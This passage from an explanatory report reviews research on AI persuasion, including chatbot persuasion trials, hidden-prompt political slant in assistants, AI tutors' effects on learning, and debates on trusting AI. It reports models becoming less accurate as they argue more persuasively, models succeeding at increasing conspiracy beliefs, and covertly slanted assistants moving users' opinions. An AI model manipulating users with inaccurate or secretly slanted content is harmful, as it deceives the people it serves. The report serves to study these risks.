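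Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The largest gain from such methods was 51%. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that picking the best one made little difference.

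A model's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6, or 27% more. Some techniques that political campaigners favour did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences and listens without judging.

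Giving the model information about the user, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no clear benefit from tailoring single messages written by GPT-4. These results measure only the added effect of personal information. They don't show that adapting to a person is useless, because a chatbot without that information can still respond to whatever the user types.

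### More facts, and more of them wrong

The factual prompt probably worked because it made the models produce more claims. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was strong (0.76), but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random, so Fresh and Shin's caution applies: a prompt that adds facts may change the conversation in other ways.

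As the models became more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker and compared its ratings with those of professionals. They judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the factual prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. In those conditions about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

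The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy dropped but it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model told to keep supplying evidence for one side runs short of good evidence and turns to bad.

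### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

If volume explains why chatbots persuade, they should beat skilled arguers who have to type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, running four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants talked by text with either a person or one of several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them included four world champions.

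The table gives each group's persuasion effect and the AI's lead over that group, in points. The two figures in the last row add up to a slightly different total because they come from only one study.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
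| Professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, and their results improved by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

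The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and message length. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, whereas the AI had averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. Under the new limits, the AI's lead was zero, give or take 1.7 points, and it made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

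This is better evidence for the role of facts than the earlier correlation, because the researchers set the limits themselves. But shorter, slower messages also made people feel less understood, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of facts. The drop in feeling understood was only about half as large, though, as the drop in how strong people found the arguments and how much they thought they had learned.

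Participants were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The contest suited the AI in some ways. Strangers communicated only in writing, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had finished. A campaigner with prepared answers might do better, and so might a friend. But none of the lay persuaders or debaters matched the AI's average, so a few weak persuaders can't explain its lead.

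### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI models, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

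Several months after one short conversation, the shift in participants' views was still 1.9 points, which is small but not trivial. That it lasted also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months. However, the researchers hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, and the interval around the 1.9 runs from 0.4 to 3.3.

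### Voters, adverts and petitions

Opinions about a presidential candidate are probably harder to change than opinions about an obscure policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. The US shift may have been smaller because American voters had already heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump.

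According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the persuasive effect lasted more than a month. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai link this to imbalances in what the models "know", which persisted even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but real campaigns may not disclose this.

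Comparing chatbots with adverts from older studies is risky, because the participants and settings differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both in one experiment. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and had others discuss the question with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

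Chen and colleagues also had chatbots argue against a $15 federal minimum wage, which raised opposition to it by 13.6 points. They estimate the effect of an advert at 5.9 points, but they took that figure from an earlier study because a technical fault left their own video blank. In both comparisons, people also gave the chatbot far more attention than the advert. The median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, and few people would choose to read that much from a campaign.

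Every model argued its assigned side in every conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 generally the least, though the gaps were modest. A second experiment that November used newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude was again the most persuasive.

Chen and colleagues used the same wording as the UK team but could not reproduce the factual prompt's general advantage. In the August experiment, the prompt made GPT-4.1 less persuasive (12.7 points instead of 17.1) and changed the other models' results by less than 2 points.

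Facts also seem to do less to get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to leave the survey and enter their name and email address on another site. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

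The factual approach was among the best at changing opinions of the petitions but the worst of eight at getting signatures (16.2 points). A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques got the most signatures (23.7 points). Conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but produced signatures mostly among people who already had.

The petition study found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The factual prompt's poor results are firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random.

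Facts about an action can still move people to take it. In the last of the experiments with professional persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 described what individual donations to Save the Children achieve, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity made their own appeals. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

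### Warnings and corrections

A short notice before a conversation with an AI can make the conversation less persuasive. In Orchinik and Rand's (2026) *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans across two experiments talked with GPT-4.1 about housing or with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. Some first read a notice saying that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone may have prompted the model to persuade them. They changed their views about half as much as those who hadn't seen the notice. Adding to the notice which way the model would argue made no clear difference, and people's general trust in AI did not measurably fall.

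The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. People also read the notice immediately before they started, so a permanent line of small print under a chat window might have much less effect. Anyone running a covert campaign would leave the notice out, so it would have to come from a platform, a school or a regulator.

Warnings can also make people less likely to accept corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on some point, such as by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to change participants' minds.

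The conversations still changed people's minds after the warning, but less. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had seen the warning, 28% less than the 1.20-point fall among those who hadn't. In the warned group, 22% abandoned the misconception altogether, compared with 34% of the others. The warned group also wrote more and argued back more. The warning may have reduced the persuasive effect by more than 28%, because everyone started out holding the misconception and some people in both groups would have softened their views without the conversation.

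The best-known use of AI conversation to correct beliefs involves conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two papers led by Thomas Costello. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), talking with a model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the researchers followed participants for two months. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models instructed to increase belief in them also succeeded. A notice that makes people warier of AI in general would probably make both kinds of conversation less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning, not simply more sceptical.

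### Slanted assistants and ordinary ones

In all these experiments, researchers instructed the model to change the user's mind. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, came closer to everyday use. They gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now long obsolete, and let them ask it whatever they liked. For two thirds of the participants, hidden text before each message gave the model a liberal or conservative slant. This set-up, which uses prompted bias, is more like an assistant secretly slanted by its operator than like a campaign tool.

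People used the model much as they would use a search engine. The first task covered little-known subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 80% of opening questions took the form "What is covenant marriage?" Fisher and colleagues made eight comparisons between a slanted model and the neutral one, by party and type of topic. In five, opinions clearly moved towards the model's slant, including among people from the opposite party. The conservative model didn't move Republicans further on conservative topics, where many already agreed with it, and the liberal model didn't move either party further on liberal topics.

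In the second task, participants divided a city's spare money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, then discussed their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who got the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal model raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6. Nearly half of all participants asked the chatbot what it thought of the budget.

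The slanted models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis. The conservative model stressed safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal model stressed fairness and vulnerable residents. Of the people who used a slanted model, 54% noticed the bias, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't.

That result is compatible with the experiments on warnings, though the two seem to conflict. Orchinik and Rand warned a randomly chosen group in advance. Fisher and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had seen any bias, when their opinions might already have changed. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

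Of the models in these studies, Fisher and colleagues' neutral model is the most like an ordinary assistant, and on the liberal topics it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left. This shift could come from latent bias in the model or from learning about the topics. One topic was the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife, and people may like the law once they know what it does. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no comparison group that read about the same topics elsewhere. The UK trials of political learning had such a group, and ordinary chatbots moved opinions about as far as a search engine did.

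The effect sizes from the persuasion experiments don't carry over to an assistant with no instruction to persuade. The 10-point effects came from models that argued one side for several minutes with paid participants. An assistant that answers a neutral question may give both sides, and its user can stop after one reply. The fall in accuracy doesn't carry over directly either, because it appeared when researchers pushed models to produce evidence for a fixed conclusion. Ordinary answers also contain many errors, but researchers need to test those answers to measure how many.

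The small effect of personalisation in the persuasion experiments is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Those experiments fixed the model's conclusion, so the user's details could change only how it argued. When an assistant has no assigned conclusion, what it knows about the user can change which side it favours, as the Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory suggested.

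## What do learners take from an AI tutor besides the lesson?

Pupils use an AI tutor to learn a subject, so any effect on their opinions would be a by-product. The clearest evidence of such an effect comes from an experiment in which adults read history summaries written by a model. They had no tutor, but the summaries were accurate and nobody had told the model to change readers' minds.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues asked 1,912 Americans to read about two events. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of ethnic minorities, and universities later set up Ethnic Studies departments.

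One group read Wikipedia's account of each event. Another read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two groups, the researchers slanted the summaries by first giving the model a list of liberal or conservative answers to survey questions. After each text, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice.

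| Text | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved average opinion a tenth of a point to the left, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one point. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound bigger than it is. Karell was more cautious, calling the effects modest in an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026).

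The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points. The researchers suggest that the conservative instructions may have produced less effective texts because they worked against the model's existing lean.

The default summaries had no statistically significant effect within any of the three groups, and a further analysis moderately favoured there being no effect. This seems to conflict with the overall result, but both findings can be right because a small effect is harder to detect in a third of the sample. Still, the overall result for default summaries is the least certain one, and it matters most for everyday use.

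### Obscure events and an imperfect baseline

Karell told Dolan that he had thought the experiment might well find no effect. He attributes the effect it did find to people's unfamiliarity with the events, and expects that a summary of the 11 September attacks would have changed few minds. But most history is as unfamiliar to a 13-year-old as the Seattle strike is to an adult. If Karell is right, pupils may be easier to influence than the people in his experiment, who were all at least 18.

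The experiment shows that GPT-4o left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, but it can't show which of the two was closer to a fair account. In *Generating the Past*, an earlier paper on the same texts, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) say that they don't regard any source as unbiased. They chose Wikipedia as the baseline because people use it. It was Google's top result for the strike and its second for the protests. The researchers had also edited the Wikipedia articles to match the length of the AI summaries.

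Both events were also left-wing campaigns, and a vivid account of what the campaigners wanted may win them sympathy even if it isn't slanted. Shu and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-4o summarise similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and found that it tended to frame those in a liberal way too. But they didn't test how these extra summaries affected readers. The experiments date from the spring of 2024, and a current model might lean differently.

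### Better marks, same slant

*Generating the Past* reports what people remembered. Its participants appear to be the same as those in the opinion study, since the sample size and the four kinds of text match. Readers of the default AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia, by 0.48 standard deviations, which means the average AI-summary reader outscored about two thirds of the Wikipedia readers. A smaller experiment with 193 people found the same difference between an AI summary and a blog post by experts at the University of Washington.

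Karell and colleagues suspect that the AI texts were simply easier to read, with shorter sentences. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. Readers of the slanted versions, both liberal and conservative, also outscored the Wikipedia readers, and those who got the conservative version did slightly better than the other AI groups. Good quiz marks after such a lesson would therefore give a teacher no reason to suspect that the text was slanted.

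Readers took the quiz right after reading, and it covered only facts that appeared in every version, so it couldn't measure what they missed when a summary left something out. Still, the study comes close to the experiment that research on AI search lacks, because it measured both knowledge and opinion after people read a summary written without instructions to take a side.

### Do AI tutors work?

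If AI tutors raise marks, schools will presumably use them more, and any effect on opinions would then reach more pupils. The evidence on learning is mixed, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in how students used the AI.

In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two maths tutors based on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that there were four 90-minute sessions. One tutor, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had safeguards. It drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

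During practice, GPT Base raised pupils' performance by 48% and GPT Tutor raised it by 127%, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper. After the researchers took the tutors away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while the safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of that loss. The same model could harm learning or leave it roughly unharmed, depending on the instructions and notes it was given. An operator who wanted to slant a tutor would change those same instructions and notes.

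Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared a purpose-built AI tutor with an active-learning class, where students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. Over two weeks in the autumn of 2023, 194 physics students learned one topic from the tutor and another in the class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* reports that they learned significantly more from the tutor, in less time. An earlier version, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported that they learned more than twice as much. According to KQED, Kestin had given the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class and told it to make students try a problem before seeing the answer. The students were therefore getting their own lecturer's material in another form, which makes this a favourable case for both learning and oversight.

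The largest trial of 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. Instructors built whatever tools they thought would help, such as practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-play exercises. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term. On exams taken without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations when analyzed by student and by 0.26 when analyzed by class. The second estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51.

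Li and colleagues credit the gains to letting teachers design the tools. But they compared those tools with a waiting list, not an off-the-shelf chatbot, so the trial can't show that the teachers' designs caused the gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT also helped. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the second result was just short of statistical significance. Some of the first gain may not be learning, because students in the AI group more often admitted breaking the test rules. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15. The average across 14 other experiments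 was 0.19.

How students used ChatGPT may explain why it helped here and did harm in Turkey. The chat logs show that most of the undergraduates who used it asked for explanations. The 9% who only had it do the work handed in much better essays, but a week later, writing without AI, they had lost that advantage. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so other differences between them may have contributed to these results. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered learners towards using AI as a tutor, and later test scores rose in four of them.

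AI tutors may match human ones for some purposes. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with people who taught one-to-one by video call, and found equivalent gains on the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. "Equivalent" meant within a quarter of a standard deviation. That margin is wider than the average effect of AI on learning in Contractor and Reyes's roundup, so AI and human tutors could still differ by enough to matter to a school.

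### School pupils over longer periods

Most of these students were adults, and most of the studies were short. A review cited in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found 44 studies of AI and learning, and 31 of them lasted eight weeks or less.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on one of the larger trials with school pupils, which also lasted eight weeks and involved 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Researchers asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which leads pupils through a problem with questions instead of giving them the answer, in half of their lessons. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations. Google makes Gemini and helped to run the trial, but the researchers registered their plans in advance.

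By contrast, the longest study found a decline in exam scores. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 for 30 months as they voluntarily took up AI. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The full loss in entrance exams appeared only after about two years, so an eight-week trial would have missed it.

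This wasn't a randomised trial, and pupils who took up AI early may have differed from the others in ways that changed over time. The pupils used general chatbots for homework, not AI tutors. According to Contractor and Reyes, the exam losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored just as well.

In the Chinese data, the losses were largest in social science subjects, where slant is most likely to matter. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* lists Doubao, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot among the most popular tools. All three are made by Chinese companies that must follow the state's rules on political content, so thousands of teenagers were doing homework with politically restricted models for up to two and a half years. The researchers had data on the students' marks but not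 on their opinions.

### Why a tutor might influence beliefs more than search does

A tutor's slant could influence what its users believe more than a search tool's would. Its users are younger and know less. A school has chosen it, which gives it some of the school's authority. Pupils use it week after week, and it may mark their work, in which case they have to repeat its account of a subject to do well. They may also have no other source open while they use it.

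The trials offer only hints about most of this. One student in the university trial told Li and colleagues that tools built around the class content "increased my trust", which suggests that the software takes on some of the course's authority. Several instructors noticed changes in how students used human help, and one said that fewer now emailed about course logistics or came to office hours. If that were common, students would have fewer chances to hear a teacher put something differently. But these remarks come from a survey and interviews, and concern subjects such as statistics, where there is less to disagree about.

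The follow-ups to the persuasion experiments showed that the effects of a single conversation mostly fade, so repetition could matter. A weekly lesson might renew the effect before it wore off, or it might equally have less effect each time as pupils got used to the tutor's habits. Karell told Dolan that effects could accumulate over many uses but that this needs further research.

Assessment might change what pupils believe, because people who have to put an argument in their own words may come to believe it. But pupils are also used to writing what the examiner wants without agreeing with it. The trials used tests to measure learning and didn't examine whether being tested on an argument leads pupils to accept it.

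Some features of tutoring may counteract slant. A tutor that asks questions presents fewer conclusions than a summary does, though it still selects the questions. Pupils also normally learn from teachers, textbooks, classmates and parents.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) comes closest to studying a civics tutor. As in Jaidka and Furniturewala's news experiment, Llama 3.1 guided people through articles instead of answering for them, this time with 152 participants and subjects such as crime and unemployment. People became more confident in their understanding when more of the chatbot's text was explanation. How much they learned depended on how actively they thought about the material, judging by the words they typed. So a tutor might leave a passive pupil surer of a subject without teaching them much. However, the study didn't vary the amount of explanation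 at random, and it measured knowledge and confidence, not opinions.

None of these trials followed school pupils through months of history or civics lessons with an AI tutor and then asked about their political views. The history experiment offers indirect evidence on one possible reason for a stronger effect, unfamiliarity with the subject, but the other reasons are untested. The effect in that experiment was a tenth of a point, and multiplying it by the number of lessons in a school year would be a guess.

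### Preferences about teaching

A tutor's behavior also reflects views about education, such as whether to explain a rule or let pupils discover it, and whether to comfort a pupil who is upset. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for such preferences. He started with 48 principles, which 23 education experts rated, and wrote three short scenarios for each, one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that broke it. In December 2025 he gave the model every pair of scenarios ten times, in German, and asked which it preferred.

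GPT-5.1's answers were very consistent. If it preferred one scenario to a second and the second to a third, it almost always preferred the first to the third. Where the experts agreed, such as on encouraging critical thinking and treating mistakes as a chance to learn, the model mostly agreed with them. The scenario it ranked lowest was a tutor that portrays Western culture as superior.

GPT-5.1 also took clear positions on questions that divided the experts. One was whether an AI should offer emotional support. Of the 17 experts who answered the final round, one wanted it to do so directly, eight wanted it to notice stress and refer the pupil to a person, and eight thought both had a place. GPT-5.1 gave high priority to scenarios on the emotional side of learning. The experts were also split over how far an AI should convey values or stay neutral, whereas GPT-5.1 strongly rejected "false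 balance", which means presenting a settled question as if it were open.

Autenrieth concludes that the model does not remain neutral where experts disagree, but his method made neutrality hard to express. The experts could say that both approaches were important, whereas GPT-5.1 had to answer "A" or "B" and could show indifference only by splitting its answers over the ten repetitions. The priority for emotional topics is also doubtful, because it is measured by the share of comparisons that the emotional scenarios won, which depends partly on how bad the bad scenarios were. A topic whose worst scenario was merely dull would win more comparisons than one that included a scenario involving cultural superiority.

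The preference against false balance matters most for contested subjects, because a tutor that acts on it has to decide which questions are settled. Few scientists would object if it treated human-caused climate change as settled. But if it treated the effect of a minimum wage on jobs as settled, it would be taking a side in a dispute among economists, and a pupil could not easily tell the two cases apart. However, Autenrieth tested only one model, and forced choices don't show what a model does in a real lesson.

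### National programmes

Some governments are now bringing AI tutors into whole school systems. On 11 December 2025, xAI announced that El Salvador would introduce Grok in more than 5,000 public schools over two years, as a personal tutor for over a million pupils. The government had chosen a single supplier, five months after xAI apologised for Grok's antisemitic posts. xAI promised joint work on datasets and on frameworks for responsible AI use in classrooms, but the company didn't say in the announcement who would write Grok's instructions for schools or who would check its answers on history and politics.

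Those answers could be sensitive. In March 2022 El Salvador's government declared a state of emergency to fight criminal gangs. Murders have since fallen steeply, and human rights groups have documented mass arbitrary arrests. Both the government and the tutor's supplier would have an interest in which of these facts the tutor mentioned.

Estonia has spread the decisions more widely. Its AI Leap programme, announced by the government in February 2025, was due to start that September with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and 3,000 teachers. A foundation backed by the state and private companies runs it. OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu, which lets educational institutions build their own chatbots with added instructions and course material. A local body can therefore decide part of what shapes the answers, but OpenAI still controls the model's training. The University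 of Tartu and Stanford University are working with OpenAI to study how the programme affects learning. If they also asked pupils about contested issues, they could supply some of the missing evidence on opinions.

Google tested its AI tutor in Sierra Leone with the education ministry's support (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the schools were government-supported and teachers received training to use the tool. Google therefore helped to measure its own product. This conflict of interest is manageable for maths scores, because outsiders can inspect the test. Deciding whether a history tutor is fair takes more judgement, so a supplier's own assessment would be less convincing.

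Stricter checks are possible on a small scale. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools, in which a human tutor supervised the AI during its sessions. Supervision gives each pupil some protection, but it requires much of the labour that AI tutors are supposed to save.

### Textbook approval as a precedent

Many countries already check what pupils are taught. In Japan and some US states, publishers submit textbooks to a ministry or board, reviewers compare them with published standards, and officials can demand changes before approving them.

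Textbook reviewers still miss problems. In 2015 a mother in Texas noticed that a caption in her son's geography textbook, which had passed the state's approval process, described Africans brought to America by the slave trade as "workers". She posted the page online, and the publisher, McGraw-Hill, apologised and rewrote the caption. With a chatbot, correcting one pupil's answer would not show how often the model gives similar answers.

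Officials who approve teaching material can also use that power to slant it. The Japanese historian Saburo Ienaga spent more than 30 years in court fighting the education ministry over changes it had demanded to his textbook. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the ministry had acted unlawfully when it made him remove a passage on Unit 731, an army unit that experimented on prisoners during the Second World War. A ministry that approved the instructions for a national AI tutor would have similar power over far more text, and there would be no author to object.

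South Korea tried to apply its textbook rules to AI. Its education ministry reviewed and approved AI digital textbooks for subjects including maths and English, and schools began using them in March 2025. In August 2025, after complaints from teachers and parents, the National Assembly voted to reclassify them from textbooks to supplementary material. These products combined fixed lessons, which reviewers could read, with software that adapted to the pupil. Reviewers of a general chatbot could read its system prompt and course material but only a sample of its answers, and the supplier could replace the model halfway through the school year.

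## Do people stop checking, and does it matter?

A pupil who takes a tutor's word for something is doing what everybody does most of the time. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without evidence of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. In this report, epistemic dependence means relying on a source for one's beliefs without being able to check it, or without trying to.

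Hardwig argues that people can rationally believe something on an expert's word without having the evidence themselves. A patient who accepts a diagnosis may have no evidence about the illness, but may have good reason to think that the doctor has done the work to get it. The chain can be longer, as when a friend cites a doctor who cites a clinical trial, but somebody at the end of it must have the evidence. Patients who insist on diagnosing themselves will mostly end up with worse beliefs, which is why Hardwig says "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". If he is right, people who rarely check an AI's answers aren't necessarily doing anything wrong.

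Whether it matters that people stop checking a source depends on whether the source deserves their trust. Relying on a source without checking it is reasonable if it has a good record on that kind of question, if somebody can discover its mistakes, and if its interests are known or harmless. A family doctor meets all three conditions fairly well. Doctors have to pass exams and keep a licence, a second doctor can catch a wrong diagnosis, and a patient who learns that a drug company pays the doctor can allow for it.

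### Does AI search deserve the same trust?

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems already qualify as authorities because they are more reliable than the people who consult them. His clearest examples are specialised, such as software that reads medical scans, which researchers can test on images with known diagnoses. An AI search tool answers questions about almost anything, and its accuracy varies by subject. Tests have found many errors in answers about recent news and voting rules, while people who asked chatbots about long-running policy debates mostly learned true things. The user sees the same fluent prose either way. Developers also keep replacing the models, so even careful measurements of accuracy may describe a model that is no longer available.

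*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a technology's authority is legitimate when users understand well enough what it does. The paper compares chatbots with calculators, which are easier to trust because people know roughly what they do. People know, for example, that a calculator can't tell them whether to raise the minimum wage. Few chatbot users could say which parts of an answer came from documents the chatbot had just fetched and which came from its training.

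AI search seems to make mistakes easier to discover, since it usually provides links. But the European Broadcasting Union's graders found serious sourcing problems in nearly a third of answers, so a linked source may not support the claim. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation, that reveal when a question is beyond a human expert's knowledge. That is too strong for chatbots, which hedge a great deal, but their hedging may reflect how their developers trained them to sound more than how likely they are to be wrong.

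Links help even less with omissions, because a reader who follows the link from a one-sided summary may well find that the summary reported the article accurately.

Encyclopaedia readers don't check much either, but one reader who spots a mistake can get it corrected for everyone. When only one person sees an AI answer, nobody else can catch its mistakes, so the same low rate of checking protects AI users less.

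Lange notes that deferring to AI is appealing partly because AI works without the social and economic pressures that human experts face. But the company that makes the AI has investors, advertisers and governments to please, and doesn't usually disclose how it chooses sources. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who think other people are biased or unreliable shift their trust to AI, which they see as more competent or neutral. If this is correct, people may rely on AI most in politics, where they most distrust human sources and where a hidden interest could do the most harm.

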